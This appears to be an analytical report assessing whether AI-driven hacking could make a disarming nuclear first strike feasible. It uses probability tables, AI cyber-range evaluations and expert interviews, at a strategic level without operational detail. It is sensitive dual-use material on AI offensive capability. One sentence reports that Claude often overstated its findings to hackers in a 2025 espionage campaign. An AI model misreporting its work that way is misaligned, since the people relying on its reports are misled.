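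Weaknesses like these could last much longer than an ordinary software flaw. They are in the underlying mathematics, so users have to switch to different algorithms, which takes longer than correcting a few lines of code. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Armed forces with old radios and satellites might take longer. If only one state knew of such a weakness, it could have a long time to exploit it.

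But the case also shows that an attacker can't easily count on being the only one who knows about a weakness. Two companies separately made such discoveries within a few months, although it is unclear from their statement whether they found the same weaknesses. They point out that labs outside the United States are doing research too. The US government also urged a faster move to newer algorithms, which protects American systems but lets rivals learn that the older ones are less safe than they seemed. A state that wanted to save the weakness for a strike would have had to stay silent and leave its own banks, companies and perhaps its armed forces exposed.

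Nothing in the statement suggests that the weaknesses affect nuclear command systems. If they did, an attacker might be able to read or forge some messages. But reading a launch order wouldn't stop it from arriving, and a forged message would have to pass any other checks the crews make.

### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Anthropic expects defenders to benefit in the long run, because developers will be able to catch flaws before they release their software. Its announcement of *Project Glasswing* (2026) calls the programme a step towards "a durable advantage" for defenders. But the company's May update warns of new risks while flaws are found quickly and patched slowly. Anthropic sells the tools that it recommends to defenders, so it has an interest in the long-run view, but Britain's NCSC reached a similar one. Its annual report said that the "structural advantage" will stay with defenders,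 who control their own systems and can monitor and change them, but that they could still waste it.

David Chismon, the NCSC official who expects AI to help attackers more for now, focuses mainly on live systems. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, he quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker whose exploit fails can try another, but a defender's mistake can break a live system, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. According to Martin, Chismon thinks nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defence safe enough to use. He recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports.

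These views are compatible because one concerns finding flaws and the other concerns installing fixes. Defenders have the advantage of owning the code, and AI can search a copy of it for flaws without endangering anything. Installing a fix on a working system is riskier and slower, and an attacker with a stock of flaws depends on that delay. The British government has already found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical, by testing AI on its own networks.

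Chismon's argument is especially strong for nuclear command systems, where a bad patch could silence a warning or block a genuine order. Their operators have good reason to test every change for months, which would leave the flaws an attacker has found open for longer. But an attacker planning a disarming strike also has much to lose from failure, so it wouldn't have all the freedom to experiment that Chismon describes. And a state with several separate command channels could patch them one at a time, so a bad patch would leave the others working.

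## How certain must a disarming strike be, and do measured success rates come near?

An attacker who has to disable 50 separate targets needs about 99.9% reliability on each one to have a 95% chance of disabling them all. No public test has shown that AI attacks are that reliable across different targets, and repeated runs against one network can't show it. But an attacker with good missile defences, or one willing to lose some cities, could accept lower reliability.

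### Why an attacker would want near-certainty

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue in their interview with 80,000 Hours that a disarming strike must be nearly certain to succeed. The attacker must hit everything at once, with what Winter-Levy calls "no room for error and no margin for testing", or risk losing its own cities. Even if the strike destroyed 95% of Russia's or China's weapons, the rest could do unacceptable damage to the United States, according to the summary in 80000_Hours' *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026). Pimpale cites a Pentagon estimate that China had about 600 warheads in 2025, so 5% would be about 30.

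Leaders would also have to believe the forecast. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. To accept this, the president would have to be equally certain that the system had identified every decoy. A claim that AI could cut off every launch order would raise the same doubts. Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI may make military deception more effective and so help preserve deterrence, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. A defender might leave a convincing fake command network for intruders to find.

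An attacker can't settle these doubts by trying the malware on the real network, because that might look like the start of a strike. It has to rehearse on a copy. Suppose the attack works in 99.9% of rehearsals, but there is a 10% chance that the copy differs from the real network in a way that defeats the attack. The overall chance of success is then only about 90%. More rehearsals on the same copy won't raise it, but better intelligence about the real network would. An intruder with hidden access could test some of the attack's assumptions, such as which software versions the network runs, without setting anything off, but couldn't test how the crews would respond.

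### Attackers who could settle for less

How certain an attacker needs to be depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose that, compared with not attacking, success is a gain of *G* and failure is a loss of *L*. Attacking is then worthwhile on average only if the probability of success exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). If failure is 20 times as bad as success is good, the threshold is about 95%. If failure is 100 times as bad, it is about 99%. Leaders don't make decisions with a formula, but this one shows why no single threshold applies to every attacker. A state that expects a nuclear war anyway has less to lose by striking first, and might accept much worse odds.

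Some states may also tolerate more damage than others. Pimpale thinks that authoritarian governments and countries already at war may be more willing to absorb losses, perhaps even a city or two. In a discussion below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author argues that a risk-tolerant attacker needs a smaller technological lead, whereas a democratic United States would want to be almost certain of avoiding a catastrophic response. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, found it persuasive that an attack with five weapons is very different from one with 300. To leave only five of 300 weapons, a disarming strike would have to destroy 98.3% of them. Winter-Levy thinks that politics, not technology, determines what counts as meaningfully limiting the damage.

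Missile defence could lower the requirement much further. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* judges a first strike too uncertain on its own, but notes that defences only have to stop the missiles that survive it. If an attacker has a 90% chance of disabling each of 50 missiles, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of disabling all 50 is only 0.5%. But if its defences could reliably stop up to ten missiles, it would escape damage about 99% of the time.

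Nobody has defences like that against a large nuclear power. Pimpale puts the accuracy of each of America's 44 interceptors at 55%. If 30 Chinese warheads survived a strike and the United States fired all 44 interceptors at them, about 10 warheads would get through on average. Against only 11 warheads, with four interceptors for each, the chance of stopping them all would be about 63%. Both figures are probably too optimistic, because they assume that decoys never fool the interceptors and that their misses are independent. The argument for accepting a less certain strike is sound, but it depends on missile defences that don't currently exist and that better hacking wouldn't provide.

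### How small failure rates add up

If an attacker succeeds against each target with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent, it succeeds against all *n* targets with probability *p*^*n*:

| Success rate on each target | All of 10 targets | All of 50 targets | All of 200 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
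| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

A 99% success rate would be superb for espionage, but with 50 targets it leaves about a 39% chance of missing at least one.

The number of targets a disarming cyberattack would have to disable is unknown. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, but an attacker wouldn't necessarily have to disable every one. In 2006, the political scientists Lieber and Press counted 799 targets for a nuclear attack on Russia, according to Pimpale. A 95% chance of destroying all 799 would require about a 99.994% chance of destroying each one. Lieber and Press proposed using 2,890 warheads, or between three and four per target on average, partly because some targets, such as silos, are hard to destroy with one.

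A hacker could do something similar by preparing several exploits for each target. If three exploits each work 90% of the time and fail independently, at least one will work 99.9% of the time. That is just enough for a 95% chance of succeeding against every one of 50 targets. This is probably the most realistic way for AI to bring a strike closer to the required reliability, because models can now write some exploits in hours. But if all three exploits depend on the same foothold, or on the same mistaken belief about what software the target runs, they will tend to fail together, and the second and third will add very little.

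### What 12 successes in 12 runs can show

GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on AISI's Zero Energy network looks like near-certainty. But a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of winning 12 times in a row. At 95% confidence, the result therefore shows only that the model's success rate on that network is above about 78%. (This is a one-sided limit. The lower end of the usual two-sided 95% interval is about 74%.)

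The standard textbook formula for uncertainty, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would be very misleading here because it gives zero whenever a model succeeds every time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this formula usually makes small AI tests look much more precise than they are. The paper recommends other methods, including a Bayesian one that starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. After 12 successes in 12 runs, that method gives a 93% chance of succeeding on the next run, but only a 13/63, or about 21%, chance of succeeding on all of the next 50.

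To show a success rate above 99% at 95% confidence, a model would need 299 runs without a failure, and to show one above 99.9%, it would need 2,995. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, these would cost about $50,000 and $500,000. A state could easily pay for either, so the small number of runs so far is not a lasting obstacle to claiming near-certainty about one network.

A smaller problem is that AISI reports success in every *completed* run, which may leave out runs that stopped early because of a technical fault. Leaving them out is reasonable in a test of the model's skill, but a military planner would have to count them as failures.

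### When retries help

If each try has a 60% chance of success, three independent tries have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, because all three fail 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the time. With eight tries, the chance of at least one success rises to 99.9%.

Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs on an easier network. Ten runs are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. At least one of three tries would succeed about 60% of the time at the lower rate and 99.8% of the time at the higher one.

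Retries help much less when a failure can alert the defender. Suppose defenders notice some failed attempts and shut the attacker out for good when they do:

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Success within three tries | Success with unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | Practically certain |
| 10% | 89% | 94% |
| 50% | 74% | 75% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

If defenders catch half of the failed attempts, allowing an attacker unlimited tries instead of three raises the chance of success by only one percentage point. In a disarming strike, one failure could also alert the operators of every other target.

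Retries also don't help if every attempt fails for the same reason. If a model always beats the same 60% of networks and never beats the other 40%, its success rate is 60%, and retries don't raise it. Real models probably fall somewhere between this case and one where every attempt is independent, since they try different approaches but may lack the one a particular network requires.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker on the same test networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker's success rate was 41–100% without defenders and 0–55% with them. On two of the networks, with 6 and 30 machines, it captured everything when there was no defender and nothing when it faced the best defence. In a military-style intelligence exercise, it took over all 16 machines without defenders and none with them. On a company-style network, the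 defence only slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of machines it took by 45%.

Besides responding to alarms, the defenders fixed weaknesses during the attack, and in some tests one defender had full control of every machine, so the results don't isolate the effect of detection. Some of the researchers work for a company that provides such exercises, and the models are older than the ones that beat Zero Energy. Still, the drop is large enough to suggest that success rates on undefended networks could greatly overstate success on defended ones.

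A defender with weaker AI may not do as well. On the company-style network, a smaller model noticed the attacker ten times as fast as the leading model did, but it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. This lends some support to the idea that a large lead in AI would help an attacker.

### When one flaw decides everything

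The calculations so far mostly treat targets as independent, which is often wrong. Suppose all 50 targets contain the same flaw and the attacker has one exploit for it, with a 90% chance of working everywhere and a 10% chance of working nowhere. Compare that with 50 separate flaws, each with its own 90% exploit:

| | 50 separate flaws | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of targets disabled | 45 | 45 |
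| Chance of disabling all 50 | 0.5% | 90% |
| Chance of disabling none | Practically zero | 10% |
| Chance that no more than 10 survive | 99% | 90% |

A shared flaw makes total success 180 times as likely as separate flaws do, though the average result is the same. If AI found such a flaw across a rival's command systems, the table, which assumes independent targets, would greatly understate the danger. But the attacker would also have a 10% chance of disabling nothing, and a single patch could remove its whole capability. An attacker whose defences can stop ten missiles would be better off with separate flaws, because those defences could handle a few survivors but not 50.

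Running different software on redundant networks reduces this danger, but it doesn't make the targets fully independent. The same contractor may have installed them all, or the attacker may have planned every intrusion from the same outdated document.

An attacker's own systems can also fail together. Pimpale suggests timing a strike to coincide with a solar flare, so that the defender would be less likely to recognise deliberate jamming. But he notes that the flare would also interfere with the attacker's missile defence. The attacker would be relying on that defence at the same time.

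### Breaking one link, cutting every channel

The layout of a command system can help either side. A launch order has to pass through several links in a row, such as a transmitter, a relay and a receiver, and the attacker only has to break one of them. If the attacker has an independent 50% chance of breaking each of three links, all three survive 12.5% of the time, so the attacker blocks the order 87.5% of the time.

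The defender's retaliation also depends on several things going right, which is a good reason not to demand 99.9% reliability from the attacker at every step. Critics of the first-strike argument sometimes count only the attacker's steps when they multiply the probabilities of success.

Redundant channels, by contrast, make the attack harder, because the attacker has to cut all of them. Against four independent channels of this kind, the attacker succeeds 0.875⁴, or about 59%, of the time. Against eight, it succeeds only 34% of the time. For a 95% chance of cutting all four channels, it needs to break each link about 77% of the time, and for a 99% chance, about 86%. Those rates are hard to achieve against secret military equipment, but they are far below 99.9%.

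A shared component weakens the redundancy. If all four channels use the same encryption device as one of their three links, breaking that device cuts every channel, and the attacker's chance of cutting all four rises from 59% to 66%. If the channels share all three links, the chance rises to 87.5%, and the extra channels add no protection.

These figures are illustrative, since outsiders don't know the real success rates or how much the channels have in common. They also cover only whether a launch order gets through. Even if the attacker cut every channel, a submarine commander might have instructions to retaliate without an order. And an attacker that only wants to delay a launch until its missiles land could succeed with a much shorter interruption than one that relies on hacking alone.

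### Which kinds of success have tests measured?

A planner would need answers to three different questions, and the public tests answer them to very different degrees:

| Question | Best public evidence | How well it answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| Does an attack keep working on one known network? | 12 of 12 and 11 of 11 runs on Zero Energy | Fairly well, if nobody is defending the network |
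| How often does AI beat a network or system it hasn't seen? | Tests on many servers and products | Partly, and not for military systems |
| Can an attacker know beforehand that a particular strike will work? | None | Not at all |

A planner who treats repeated runs against the same networks as evidence about new ones could become overconfident. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a similar problem in repeated tests of AI coding. When researchers pooled all the runs, the usual margin of error was about twice as wide as it should have been for the same problems, but only about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

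Tests across many targets give much lower success rates than Zero Energy does. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) describes an experiment with 19 models and 300 servers, in which the models had no specific knowledge of their targets. The best success rate was 69.3%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way if each server counts as one independent trial, so the test measures success across different targets better than any number of runs on one network. At a 69.3% success rate, the chance of beating 50 independent targets in a row would be about one in 90 million.

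These were controlled servers. The models date from June 2026 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, where it succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%. At this pace, the success rate on hard challenges may soon be well above 39%. But a disarming strike would have to include the best-protected systems, and neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite".

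*AgentCyberRange* (2026) also measures attacks across several test networks. It found that leading models could complete a meaningful share of realistic tasks and could sometimes alter their malicious code to get past a machine's defences. More tests like this would help show whether success rates come near what a disarming strike requires, especially if they included human defenders and unfamiliar equipment.

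The third question requires a different kind of test. Researchers could give an attacker incomplete intelligence about a secret network, as a state might have, ask it to estimate its chance of success, and then allow it one attempt on the real network. After repeating this on many networks, they could check whether the attacks it rated 99% likely to work succeeded 99% of the time. A defence ministry could run such tests on its own systems, but no public test appears to have done so. The known evidence about how well AI judges its own work is discouraging, since Claude often overstated its findings to the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign.

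Even a good record of forecasts would come from other networks, so leaders would still have to judge whether their target was similar enough for that record to apply. A rival has a strong incentive to make its network different.

### When a discovered intrusion backfires

A failed attempt may leave the attacker worse off than not trying. Winter-Levy warns that keeping access to a rival's nuclear command system risks discovery, and that anything resembling a cyberattack on it could set off a spiral of escalation. The defender might fear that it is about to lose its weapons and launch them while it still can, which is the attack the intrusion was meant to prevent.

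The risk of discovery grows with the number of intrusions and how long they must stay hidden. Suppose an attacker keeps access to 50 systems for a year, and each intrusion has a 0.1% chance of discovery every month. The chance that the defender finds at least one is about 45%. If the monthly risk is 1%, that chance rises to 99.8%. An attacker could reduce the risk by breaking in later, but would then have less time to study the systems and confirm that its attack would work.

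A defender that found the malware in peacetime probably wouldn't launch right away. It could disconnect the affected system, switch to a backup and look for other intruders. It might also assume the malware was there to spy. A state that trusts its submarines to survive has much less reason to launch in a hurry, since it can retaliate later. The danger would be greatest in a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack and can't tell what else the intruder has reached.

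If the defender found an intruder, it could ruin the strike by raising its alert level, without launching anything. Pimpale thinks a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind, because Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison and most of their submarines in port. On higher alert, the defender could send the launchers onto the roads and more submarines to sea. The attacker would then have more targets to find and fewer working exploits.

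Other measures that protect a deterrent can make an accident more likely. Winter-Levy mentions states giving launch authority to lower-ranking officers for fear of interference with their command systems. That makes it harder for an attacker to stop retaliation by cutting off the leaders, but it also means more people could start a war by mistake.

A cyberattack could be dangerous even if nobody identified it as one. According to Pimpale, a solar flare disabled American early-warning radars in 1967, and leaders briefly mistook the failure for Soviet jamming. The United States did not launch, so people can recover from this kind of mistake. But a disabled sensor can look like the start of an attack, and an attacker that disabled several at once would be relying on the other side to hesitate.
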